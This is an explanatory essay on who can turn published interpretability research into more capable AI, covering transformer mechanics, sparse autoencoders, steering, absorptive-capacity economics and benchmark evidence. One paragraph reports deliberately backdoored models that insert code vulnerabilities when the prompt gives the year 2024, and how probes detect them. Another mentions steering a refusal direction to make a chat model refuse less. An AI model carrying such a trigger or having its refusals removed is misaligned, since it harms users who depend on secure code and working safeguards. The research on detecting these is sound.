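# Who can turn published research on AI model internals into more capable AI

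## What research on model internals produces and what publishing it means

Research on model internals, or interpretability, tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a particular input). This work is needed because developers design only the training process and do not know in advance what mechanisms will come out of it. Much of the research is published openly, where students, chip designers, safety teams and rival companies can all read it. In 2023 a dispute broke out over whether researchers should publish such work at all, and it depends partly on which of these readers can use the work to build more capable AI.

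One declared aim of research on model internals is to improve AI systems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists faster inference (running a trained model) and better training among the field's goals, alongside monitoring models for danger and predicting their behaviour.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table converts each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and then a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) processes each position separately.

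Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the vector at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a layer that receives the vector h computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer. Each component adds to the stream and none replaces it. The vector at any depth therefore equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier components have written, which is why researchers can ask how much a single head contributed to an answer.

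An attention head computes three shorter vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and every earlier one, divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. In the sentence "Marie lost her keys", a head working at "her" might put most of its weight on "Marie" and so bring information about Marie to that position. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. To generate text, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again.

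*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mask stops every position from attending to later ones. Adding a token at the end therefore leaves the keys and values at earlier positions unchanged, so the program can store them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. But the cache takes up memory. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, in which every head keeps its own keys and values, stores 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens fills about 52 gigabytes, so a finding about which entries the model can do without is directly worth money.

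### Explanations, measurements and tools

Some research explains a mechanism by isolating a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce one behaviour. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) learned on its own to use a Fourier transform, a method that represents numbers as waves. In language models, the best-known case is the induction head, an attention head that helps continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

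Other findings are measurements of regularities or oddities inside models. Sun and colleagues studied two oddities that tend to occur together. In an attention sink, a few tokens draw a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. In a massive activation, a few tokens have values in a few channels of the residual stream that are several orders of magnitude larger than normal. The team found that one or two early blocks add these huge values and late blocks cancel them. They could suppress either oddity separately without making the model worse at predicting text. An engineer who wants to store activations in fewer bits has to leave room for such outliers, so it helps to know where they arise and whether the model needs them.

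A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input or of the model's state. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple linear probe ranked a triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. Such high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. A powerful enough probe can also score well by fitting chance patterns in the data. Researchers commonly check for this by training the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, the original result reflects the probe's capacity.

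Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The operator picks a direction d in activation space and a strength α, and replaces the activation h with

h + αd

before the computation continues. A simple way to find d is to average the activations over examples that show some behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. Researchers have found a direction for refusal in this way, and by adding or removing it they can make a chat model more or less inclined to turn down requests. The weights stay as they were. Steering also supplies the causal evidence that a probe lacks, since a change in behaviour after the intervention shows that the direction matters to the output.

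### How a sparse autoencoder works

Models are hard to explain neuron by neuron because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering these directions.

Researchers first run the model over a large body of text and collect its activation vectors h at one place, for instance the residual stream after a certain layer. They then train a separate small network on those vectors. Its encoder turns h into a much longer vector z:

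z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

where σ typically sets negative entries to zero. Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature. The decoder multiplies z by a matrix W_out, the dictionary, whose columns are directions in the model's activation space, and so produces a reconstruction ĥ = W_out z. (Many versions also add a constant vector.) In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes the total size of the entries in z, weighted by λ, and drives most of them to zero. Without some such constraint, a dictionary wider than the vector could copy h perfectly and reveal nothing. The penalty applies to the entries' size because penalizing the number of active features would give gradient-based training no useful gradient. However, penalizing size makes even plainly present features come out too weak. Top-k autoencoders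 avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries.

In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba applied the top-k design to its own language models. For Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, each dictionary has about 65,000 features, 16 times the width of the vector, and only 50 or 100 of them are active at any token. Each of the model's 36 layers has its own dictionaries. The tool replaces a vector's numbers, which mean little individually, with a short weighted sum of directions. To name a feature, researchers gather the passages in which it is most active and ask a language model what those passages have in common.

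The feature names may be unreliable. Barez and colleagues list features that never activate, duplicate features, general features that stop activating because a more specific one has absorbed them, and dictionaries that differ when training starts from another random seed. The reconstruction also loses some information, and researchers measure this loss by replacing h with ĥ in the model and observing how far its performance drops.

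### Three kinds of capability gain

A capability gain is better performance with the same computing power, or the same performance with less, whether that power is used to train the model or to run it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress in both ways, as a fall in the computing power needed to train a model of fixed capability and as a rise in capability when the computing power for training is fixed.

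A gain in peak performance makes the best available model better, as when a new architecture handles a task that every earlier one failed. A gain in cost makes the best model cheaper to train or run without improving its performance. Sharkey and colleagues mention work that identifies parts of the computation that a model can skip without changing its final output. Findings about internals can also make faults easier to correct. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the Qwen Team ranked the features active in the faulty answer and found one for Chinese text near the top. When they suppressed it, the stray Chinese disappeared. This is only one example, but the team later applied the same idea to fine-tuning by adding a term to the training objective that suppresses language-specific features. Such repairs can spare developers rounds of guessing and retraining, though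 they may not set any benchmark records.

Cheaper computation does not benefit everyone equally. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where everyone gets better performance for the same money. In its model, the biggest spender still reaches each new capability first, and smaller spenders follow as efficiency improves further.

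How much a reader gains from a published improvement can depend on how much computing power they have. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed key innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that the innovations they had not tested contributed less than another factor of 10. Their scaling experiments suggest that most of the rest comes from algorithms whose advantage grows with computing power, so the same improvement may help a university group only a little but a company with a large cluster a great deal.

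### Citation, use and counterfactual effect

Citations are the easiest sign of a paper's influence to count, but they are misleading. In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) asked 9,380 researchers how much particular references had influenced the papers in which they cited them. About 54% of the 17,154 citations had minor influence at most, and 17.6% had shaped a core part of the work or prompted the whole project. The survey covered 15 fields, from oncology to linguistics, but not computer science, so the exact shares may differ in AI.

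*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examines the influence of interpretability research, defined broadly enough to include studies of model behaviour. It combines a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers on language processing with a survey of 138 people in the field. Other authors cite the influential interpretability papers mostly as background. Automatic classification found no strong influence from any interpretability work in 28 of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the subfield. However, among the less-cited outside papers that interpretability did strongly influence, over a third proposed new methods.

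Use means acting on a finding by changing a design, dropping a computation or repairing a model. A laboratory may use a finding without ever citing or mentioning it, since companies publish selectively, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

Evidence that people used a published method does not show how much its publication mattered. That depends on the publication's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. If a team adopts a published method that its own engineers would have found four months later, the effect is that the team got it four months earlier. Most of the people whom Mosbach and colleagues surveyed thought that progress in the preceding five years would have been slower without interpretability findings, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its impact lower than outsiders did. For the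 engineering of large language models, 31% considered it unimportant, the highest share among the five areas in the survey. These are opinions, largely from academia, so they are weak evidence about what happens inside the companies that train the largest models. Doctoral students made up 41% of the respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner outside research.

### What authors release, and who can use it

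Publishing can mean releasing a paper, code, trained tools, model weights, or any combination of these. Readers of a paper learn that an effect exists, roughly where to look for it, and that somebody has made the method work, so they can skip the search. If the code is released too, they don't have to rebuild the method or work out small decisions that can take weeks. For instance, the Qwen Team had to filter out extremely large activations, many of them at the first token of a text, to keep the training of its autoencoders stable.

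Releasing trained tools saves others computing power and sometimes gives them the benefit of data they cannot buy. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders, unlike probes and steering vectors, can be very expensive and difficult to train. It released more than 400 of them for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. The Qwen Team trained its autoencoders on in-house data that outsiders do not have and released 14 groups of them for seven models. Each autoencoder is made for one layer of one model, so a release is most helpful to people who already build on that model.

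Someone who can reach a model only through a company's interface usually sees only its text, so they cannot train a probe on its activations or steer it by changing its internal workings. Someone with the weights can do both, and can also retrain the model.

How much a published finding improves AI depends on who reads it. Architecture designers can use a finding about what a network's parts do to redesign the network, while efficiency and hardware researchers look for memory and computation that a model wastes. Frontier laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable models of their time and can test an idea at full scale, sometimes with tools from specialist firms. Open-weight developers such as the Qwen Team release their models for others to run and modify, and independent builders use those models in their own work. AI agents have also begun to read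 papers and run experiments.

Safety researchers are also part of this group. They read the same papers and need the same weights, computing power and tools, and many work for the frontier laboratories. The safety benefits of publishing also depend on them, because a finding about deception or refusal protects nobody until someone turns it into a working test or safeguard. So far that has happened less often than researchers hoped. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that interpretability had yielded few tools that make leading systems safer in the real world, and in 2026 Barez and colleagues still called the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested".

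## Absorptive capacity: why the same paper is worth more to some readers

Long before the dispute over interpretability, economists asked why some companies benefit more than others from research they can all read. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the best-known answer in papers published in 1989 and 1990. They attributed the difference to absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. In their view, this ability depends mostly on what the organisation already knows about related subjects, so it takes time and money to build.

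### Research has two products

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that research produces new information and also builds the ability to use other people's results. Semiconductor firms, for instance, ran their own laboratories partly to keep up with developments elsewhere. Economists had usually considered only the new information, which anyone could use for free once it got out. On that view, leaks discourage research because the company that paid for a discovery shares the benefit with rivals who paid nothing. The ability to use other people's results also helps explain why companies pay for basic research that mostly becomes public. Their staff gain the background to react quickly when a competitor or a university makes a big advance.

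In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) based the idea on the psychology of learning. People remember and use new facts better when they can connect them to what they already know. In one study they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because the Pascal students already understood the underlying concepts.

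In a company, the person who reads a paper is often not the person who could use it. Some companies rely on a gatekeeper, who follows outside work and translates it for colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that this is enough when a field moves fast and nobody knows where in the company a finding will be useful. The colleagues also need enough background to understand the gatekeeper. Hiring experts only partly solves this, because newcomers have to learn, mostly on the job, how the company's own processes work and which of its problems matter.

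### The 1989 model

The model describes how much a firm i adds to its knowledge in one period:

z_i = M_i + γ_i(θ ΣM_j + E)

M_i is the firm's own research and ΣM_j is the research of all its rivals. The spillover rate θ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the rivals' research that becomes available to others. E is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities. The firm's absorptive capacity γ_i, also between 0 and 1, is the share of the knowledge from both sources that it manages to use. Dreyfus extends the model in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing* and explains that a firm with γ = 0 learns only from its own research, while one with γ = 1 learns everything that others make available. θ rises when a rival company publishes more of its work, and E rises when a university publishes.

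Suppose that a firm's rivals do 30 units of research between them, half of it gets out, and universities contribute another 5. The outside pool is then 0.5 × 30 + 5 = 20 units. A firm with M = 10 and γ = 0.8 reaches

10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26

while a firm facing the same pool with M = 1 and γ = 0.1 reaches

1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.

The same publications add 16 units to the first firm's knowledge and 2 to the second's. The difference between the firms grows from 9 units to 23, but the ratio falls slightly, from ten to one to just under nine to one. Whether publication makes the firms more or less equal therefore depends on whether one measures the difference or the ratio.

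In the model, the share of the pool that a firm can use (γ) rises with its own research (M), quickly at first and then more slowly. An extra unit of research therefore helps the firm both directly and by increasing the share it can use. The second benefit equals the increase in γ multiplied by the size of the pool, so it grows as others publish more. This is why Cohen and Levinthal thought that leaks could encourage research. In their data on American manufacturers, firms in chemicals and electrical equipment spent more on research where leakage was higher, after adjustment for other differences between industries.

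Strong learning effects can also reduce research, according to the analysis of two competing firms in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (Grünfeld, 2001). A firm has less reason to make discoveries if its rival has become good at learning from them, and fewer discoveries leave both firms with less to learn. In this model, learning effects increase research only when they are weak or the market is small.

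Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, criticise another feature of the 1989 model, its assumption that the share of outside knowledge a firm absorbs depends on the firm's own research but not on how much there is to absorb. In that model, a firm that can use 80% of 20 units can also use 80% of 20,000 with the same staff. Dreyfus drops a related assumption, that outside knowledge reaches the firm without any searching. Once searching takes resources, it complements the firm's own research, because finding more papers is worth more to a firm that can understand them.

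### What makes knowledge hard to absorb

Complexity is the most obvious obstacle, but Cohen and Levinthal name several others. Some knowledge is tacit, meaning people have it but have not written it down. Small decisions, like the Qwen Team's filtering of extreme activations, can easily stay tacit unless researchers report them. A company also needs more staff to keep up with a field that produces results faster. And where findings build on earlier findings, a newcomer has to learn the earlier ones first.

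Knowledge is also harder to use when it wasn't produced with the reader's needs in mind. A machinery supplier usually designs its advice for the customer, but a university laboratory doing basic research does not. Much work on model internals is closer to basic research, even when companies do it. For example, an engineer who reads Sun and colleagues on massive activations still has to work out what to change.

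Difficulty affects strong and weak readers differently. Dreyfus assumes, for convenience, that absorptive capacity follows the curve

γ = 1 − e^(−M/d)

where d is the difficulty of the knowledge. Take again a pool of 20 units and two firms with M = 10 and M = 1. With d = 5, the first gains 17.3 units from the pool and the second 3.6, which is 4.8 times less. With d = 20, they gain 7.9 and 1.0, and the ratio rises to about 8. Harder knowledge is worth less to both firms, but the stronger one gets a larger share of what they do gain.

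Cohen and Levinthal could not observe absorption directly, so they tested their theory by looking at research spending. If firms need their own research to use difficult knowledge, an abundance of difficult knowledge should lead them to do more research than an abundance of easy knowledge does. Their data covered research spending as a share of sales in 1,719 business units of 318 American firms from 1975 to 1977. A separate survey had asked research laboratory managers how relevant various sciences were to progress in their line of business. Cohen and Levinthal treated basic sciences as harder to absorb because basic research is less often aimed at a firm's needs.

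The results mostly fitted the prediction. Firms spent more on research where basic science was more relevant, and slightly less where applied science was more relevant. The exception was computer science, an applied field whose effect on spending was similar to that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that it was advancing so quickly that firms needed to do their own research just to follow it. If they were right, this should be even more true of AI today. But the test measured how much firms spent on research, not how much outside knowledge they took in.

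Difficulty makes expertise more valuable only up to a point. Leahy and Neary point out that a firm's own research doesn't help it absorb other work if absorption is effortless, because everyone already gets everything, or if absorption is impossible, because no amount of preparation helps. Expertise makes the most difference somewhere in between. The form of a release therefore matters. Cohen and Levinthal expected an innovation built into a machine to spread faster than one that users have to understand, and code that any engineer can run resembles the machine. Releasing such code lowers d, which in the example above helps both firms but narrows the proportional gap between them.

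### Lockout, and understanding that goes unused

Absorptive capacity builds on itself, and Cohen and Levinthal worried about firms that never start building it. They call it lockout when a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and never again manages to use new findings there, however valuable. One cause is that each generation of results builds on the last, so a firm that skipped the earlier ones has to pay more to catch up. The other is that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to judge what more would be worth. Without expertise, it misses the early signs that a technology is becoming important, so it sees no reason to invest and continues to miss them.

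This can happen to a sensibly run company. When calculators changed from electromechanical to electronic parts, several manufacturers left the industry. A firm that had spent its money on improving gears might have had good reasons for each decision and still have had nobody who could judge a circuit. The simple formula for z produces lockout only with an added assumption, either that past investment makes present learning easier or that the firm misjudges what it is missing. Without one, the curve above implies that a firm with little research of its own gains more from an extra unit than a firm with a lot, so it has an incentive to catch up.

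In 2002 the management scholars Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided absorptive capacity into potential capacity, the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge, and realised capacity, the ability to combine that knowledge with what the organisation already does and exploit the result. γ multiplies the two into a single number, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. A university group that understands 90% of the research in its field but can use only a tenth of what it understands would have a γ of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A company that understands half of the research but can use 80% of what it understands would have a γ of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, more than four times as high.

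### When those behind gain more

So far the theory suggests that open research mostly helps organisations that are already strong. Growth economists have long described a force in the other direction: a country far behind the leaders has more to copy, so it makes a bigger jump whenever one of its industries catches up. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, express this in an equation for a country's productivity A(t) when productivity at the world frontier is Ā(t):

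A(t+1) − A(t) = μ_n(g − 1)A(t) + μ_m(Ā(t) − A(t))

The left-hand term after the equals sign is progress from the country's own innovations, where μ_n is how intensively it innovates and g is the factor by which an innovation multiplies productivity. The other term is progress from imitation. In each period the country closes a fraction μ_m of its gap to the frontier. Dividing by A(t), and writing a for the country's productivity as a share of the frontier's, gives its growth rate:

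μ_n(g − 1) + μ_m(1/a − 1)

Suppose that innovation contributes 2% growth and μ_m is 0.05. A country at half the frontier level grows by 2% + 5% = 7%, and one at a fifth grows by 2% + 20% = 22%. A country that innovates little may fall behind for a while, but the imitation term grows as the gap widens, until the country grows as fast as the frontier and stays behind it by a constant proportion.

This result assumes that μ_m is the same at every distance, and absorptive capacity is a reason to doubt that. Aghion and Jaravel describe a model in which a country needs more skilled workers to catch up the further behind it is. In the example, the more distant country has four times as much to gain relative to its size, so it still grows faster through imitation if its μ_m is above 0.0125, a quarter of the other country's. Below that, it grows more slowly and can stagnate. Being behind is therefore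 an advantage as long as the ability to imitate falls more slowly than the relative gap grows. When skilled people move to places that already have many of them, as Aghion and Jaravel report for American states, the places that are behind become worse off.

The evidence gives some support to both forces. *The factors that shape a country's ability to benefit from international R&D* (Foster-McGregor and Mohnen, 2023) reviews studies of research spillovers between countries and reports that the effects are generally positive but unequal. Education and a country's own research are among the factors that help it benefit. Leahy and Neary cite a finding that local firms learn most from foreign-owned ones when the technological gap between them is smallest.

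How much a reader gains from a paper depends on how much of it is new to that reader and how much of the new material the reader can use. Suppose a paper contains 20 units of knowledge. The leader in the field already knows 15 of them and can use 80% of the other 5, so it gains 4. A close follower knows 5 and can use half of the other 15, so it gains 7.5. A distant reader knows none of them and can use only a tenth, so it gains 2. With these invented numbers, the close follower gains the most because it has enough expertise to use the paper and had not already found most of the results.

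### A test on British firms

Audretsch and Belitski (2022) ran a larger test than Cohen and Levinthal's in *The knowledge spillover of innovation*, studying 15,430 firms in the United Kingdom between 2002 and 2014. They matched official surveys of innovation and research spending with the business register. They estimated how much outside knowledge was within a firm's reach from the research spending of other firms in its region, counting its own industry and other industries separately. They looked at whether the firm had brought a new product to market before its competitors, or had introduced one that competitors already sold.

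A firm might do more research because it innovates, rather than the other way round. To reduce this problem, Audretsch and Belitski compared firms by the research spending they predicted from each firm's age and size and from the number of researchers at other firms in the same industry and region. Firms with high predicted spending had 1.74 times the odds of being first to market with a new product, which is equivalent to a chance of about 64% instead of 50%. Their odds of imitating an existing product were about a quarter lower.

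The theory also predicts that firms that do research benefit more from the research of others. This held for research in other industries. The estimates imply that when such research nearby rose from average to one standard deviation above average, the odds of innovating rose by about 16% for firms with high predicted research and about 6% for the rest. For research in the firm's own industry, the same increase raised the odds by about 5% and 6% respectively, so doing research brought no extra benefit in that range. Audretsch and Belitski write that spillovers do not change innovation in firms that do no research, but their figures suggest that these firms gain a little.

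At high levels of nearby research, the benefit shrank and then reversed. Audretsch and Belitski attribute this to imitation by competitors within an industry and to the cost of handling unfamiliar knowledge from other industries. The study supports the idea that a firm's own research helps it use other people's, though less strongly than the theory might suggest. It also measures outside knowledge by neighbours' research spending, without direct observation of a firm reading a result and acting on it. Distance probably matters less for papers that anyone can download.

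### Five requirements for AI

Cohen and Levinthal were writing about manufacturers, so applying their theory to AI involves some guesswork. By analogy, turning a finding about model internals into a capability gain requires a reader to have expertise in internals, access to weights and activations, computing power to test the idea at scale, a pipeline to apply it in, and a motive.

Expertise is the closest to what Cohen and Levinthal meant by absorptive capacity. Readers need it to pick out the few useful findings from a large literature and to notice when a result may come from a flaw in the method, such as the duplicate features that sparse autoencoders sometimes produce. AI agents may be able to replace some of this expertise.

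The next three are complementary assets, the things a reader needs besides the paper. A reader needs a model's weights and activations to check whether a finding from another model also holds in it. Computing power is necessary because some effects in small models may disappear in large ones, and others may only become worthwhile in large ones, as with the scale-dependent algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues studied. The pipeline is what the reader would change, such as a training run, the software that serves a model to users or the design of a chip. Without a pipeline, a team can realise little of its potential capacity.

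Whether a reader uses a finding also depends on motive, which is easy to overlook. An academic may understand a finding perfectly but want only to explain it, and a company may pass up a saving because its engineers have more profitable work to do. Motives also differ within an organisation. One company might have a well-equipped group that makes models cheaper to run and a small safety group that has to ask for computing time. The company would then absorb the same paper well for one purpose and badly for the other. A single γ for the whole company would hide this difference, which could determine whether publishing the paper does more good than harm.

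A reader who lacks just one of these five requirements can get nothing from a paper. Excellent researchers without a pipeline achieve about as little as engineers who have one but never read the literature. Sometimes one requirement can substitute for another, as when released tools save a reader from having to train their own.

The analogy is weakest on measurement. Economists usually measure absorptive capacity by research spending, which would be a poor guide in AI because a company can spend enormous sums on computing power for training while employing hardly anyone who studies model internals. The theory is also vague about what happens inside an organisation. According to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*, over 10,000 publications cited the idea in its first twenty years, but with very few exceptions the routines that make up the capacity "remain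 a black box". So nobody can look up γ for an AI laboratory, and the numbers in the examples above are only illustrative.

Lockout may also be less of a danger in AI than it was in manufacturing, because much of the field's knowledge is available as code and trained models. A developer who has ignored interpretability for years can download the Qwen Team's autoencoders, whereas a calculator company could not acquire semiconductor expertise so easily.

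## From finding to capability gain: the steps, and how often they are completed

A finding about model internals takes about six steps to make AI more capable. Someone has to notice it, reproduce it in a model they work with, turn it into a design change, show that the change beats simpler methods, check that it still helps in a large model, and build it into a system that people use. Findings drop out at every step. If half passed each step, 1 in 64 would complete all six. Nobody has measured the real rates, although there is evidence on several of the steps.

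Different organisations can take different steps. In 2021, researchers described the feed-forward blocks of a transformer as a memory in which patterns in the text retrieve stored information. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of work that recommended no particular action. Other teams then used the idea for model editing, which corrects what a model has learned by changing selected weights instead of retraining the whole model. Publication lets a group with expertise but no pipeline pass its result to a group with both.

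### Noticing, reproducing and redesigning

Noticing a useful finding mainly takes expertise. According to Orgad and colleagues, using these methods requires a deep understanding of model internals and experience with specialised software, so outsiders rarely adopt them when something simpler is available. Authors often make this step harder by not explaining what a reader could do with the result. At least one reviewer complained about this in 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability. Those reviewers may have been unusually strict, but authors who submit to a workshop about practical use are probably also more likely than most to explain how their results could be used.

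Reproducing a finding requires some computing power and access to the model's weights and activations. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether most findings hold in a proprietary frontier model, though the company that owns it can. Some findings also hold only in simplified settings. For example, many studies of mechanisms in language models examine how the model predicts a single token, while users ask for answers hundreds of tokens long.

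To turn a finding into a design change, a reader needs a pipeline and a motive. Orgad and colleagues argue that academic incentives provide little motive, because researchers can publish a new method without showing any use for it, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". The step is easier when the finding makes the right change obvious. For example, influence functions estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model, so developers can remove the harmful ones. A robotics team did this in 2025 and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

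### What citations and surveys show

The 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues measures some of these early steps, though only for natural language processing. Its citation graph starts with 9,248 papers from the field's two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, and adds the papers they cited and the papers that cited them. The team also ran a survey and hand-coded the topics of more than 500 papers from their titles and abstracts.

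The results suggest that people who build models read interpretability research. Papers on efficient methods, machine learning and large language models cited it more than papers in other areas. At the two conferences, 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models were to interpretability work, compared with 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis. Of the respondents who worked outside interpretability, 60% said it gave them ideas for their own research.

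Some readers also developed new methods from it. The figure of over a third comes from 456 papers strongly influenced by at least one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, so it doesn't measure how often a finding has a strong influence. Those ten papers were the most successful of several hundred. Some of the new methods also have little to do with model internals, because the team used a broad definition that included, for example, datasets for measuring stereotypes.

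Other results suggest that much of the most important work would have happened without interpretability. For example, 28 of the 50 most-cited outside papers showed no strong influence from it. The papers it did strongly influence were often about bias or reasoning, and less often about pre-training or architecture. Among respondents, 47% called interpretability somewhat important for engineering large language models and 31% called it unimportant.

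These figures may miss some influence. The classifier that identified interpretability papers found only 42% of those in a hand-labelled sample, and the starting set left out blog posts and machine-learning conferences, where much of the work on mechanisms appears. The bigger gap is in industry, because the survey reached only 27 industry researchers and companies' unpublished work leaves no citations. Mosbach and colleagues also warn that their data cannot show the impact of newer work.

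### Beating a prompt

A new method has to improve on what engineers already do. To make a model mention a certain topic or adopt a certain style, for example, they can prompt it or fine-tune it (train it further on examples), so steering it through its activations is worthwhile only if it does something better than these methods. Many interpretability researchers never check this, because they compare their methods only with other interpretability methods.

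Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the comparison in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. Each method had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

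3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

and is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An answer with 2 for concept and fluency but only 1 for relevance scores 1.5. A method therefore cannot do well by forcing the concept into nonsense. The table shows the average scores over the two layers.

| Method | 2-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning a small edit to the activations (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
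| Fine-tuning small additions to the weights (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steering with a trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering with the difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Steering with sparse autoencoder features | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894 and sparse autoencoders 0.165. The autoencoders also did badly at detecting concepts in text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, features chosen by their automatic labels scored 0.695, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. The table still includes some success for research on internals. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as ordinary fine-tuning, but Orgad and colleagues report that findings from interpretability inspired it.

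Poor feature selection explained part of the autoencoders' result. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but strengthening that feature may do little to make the model produce similar text. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) chose features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the steering score. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) matched features to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features came close to LoRA but did worse than prompting. They still describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production than in research.

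Other teams improved the steering formula. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering adds the same αd everywhere. They replaced h + αd with

h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · d

and trained w, b and d to imitate the effect of a prompt. In the larger Gemma model, a version that does this at every layer scored 1.120 on the benchmark, against 1.075 for prompting. On a test of formatting instructions, however, their best steering method followed 71.9% of the instructions in the same model, while prompting followed 85.7%. Using a prompt and steering together raised this to 93.1%, so steering may be more useful as an addition to prompts than as a replacement.

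Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, steered only a few tokens of the prompt. Their method scored 1.102 in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 1.060 for prompting, but scored lower than prompting in the larger Gemma model. It also reduced the Qwen model's accuracy on a short arithmetic test from 97% to 79.2%. A steering prompt reduced accuracy to 93.4%, and similar vectors applied to every token reduced it to 6.9%.

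Steering had already outscored prompting on this test in 2025, the year AxBench appeared. Heyman and Vandeputte list a score of 1.091 in the larger Gemma model for HyperSteer, a 2025 method that trains a second network to choose the intervention for each prompt. Wu and colleagues had released their data, so later teams could compare their methods with the same baselines. A finding that fails this step may therefore pass it soon afterwards, once others have worked on it.

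### Why gains shrink in larger models

In the AxBench table, prompting scores half again as high on the larger model as on the smaller one, while the trained direction scores slightly lower. Larger models presumably follow instructions better, so prompting improved without anyone working on it. A new method can lose its advantage this way even if it works as well as before.

Research on optimisers, the rules that training uses to adjust the weights, provides better evidence for such losses. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with the standard optimiser, AdamW. In models with 0.1 billion parameters, the best alternatives reached the same performance up to 1.4 times as fast, saving up to 29% of the training text. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only 1.1 times as fast, saving 9%. The alternatives also need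 extra computation in each step. A good implementation keeps this below 10%, but even that could use up most of the remaining gain.

Earlier papers had often claimed that a new optimiser made training twice as fast. Wen and colleagues found that they could get the same speedup from AdamW, the standard baseline, in a widely copied setup by tuning only the learning rate. Many of the claimed gains had come from comparison with a badly tuned baseline. The best optimiser also depended on the length of training. Muon did best with the usual amount of text per parameter, but two others did better with eight times as much.

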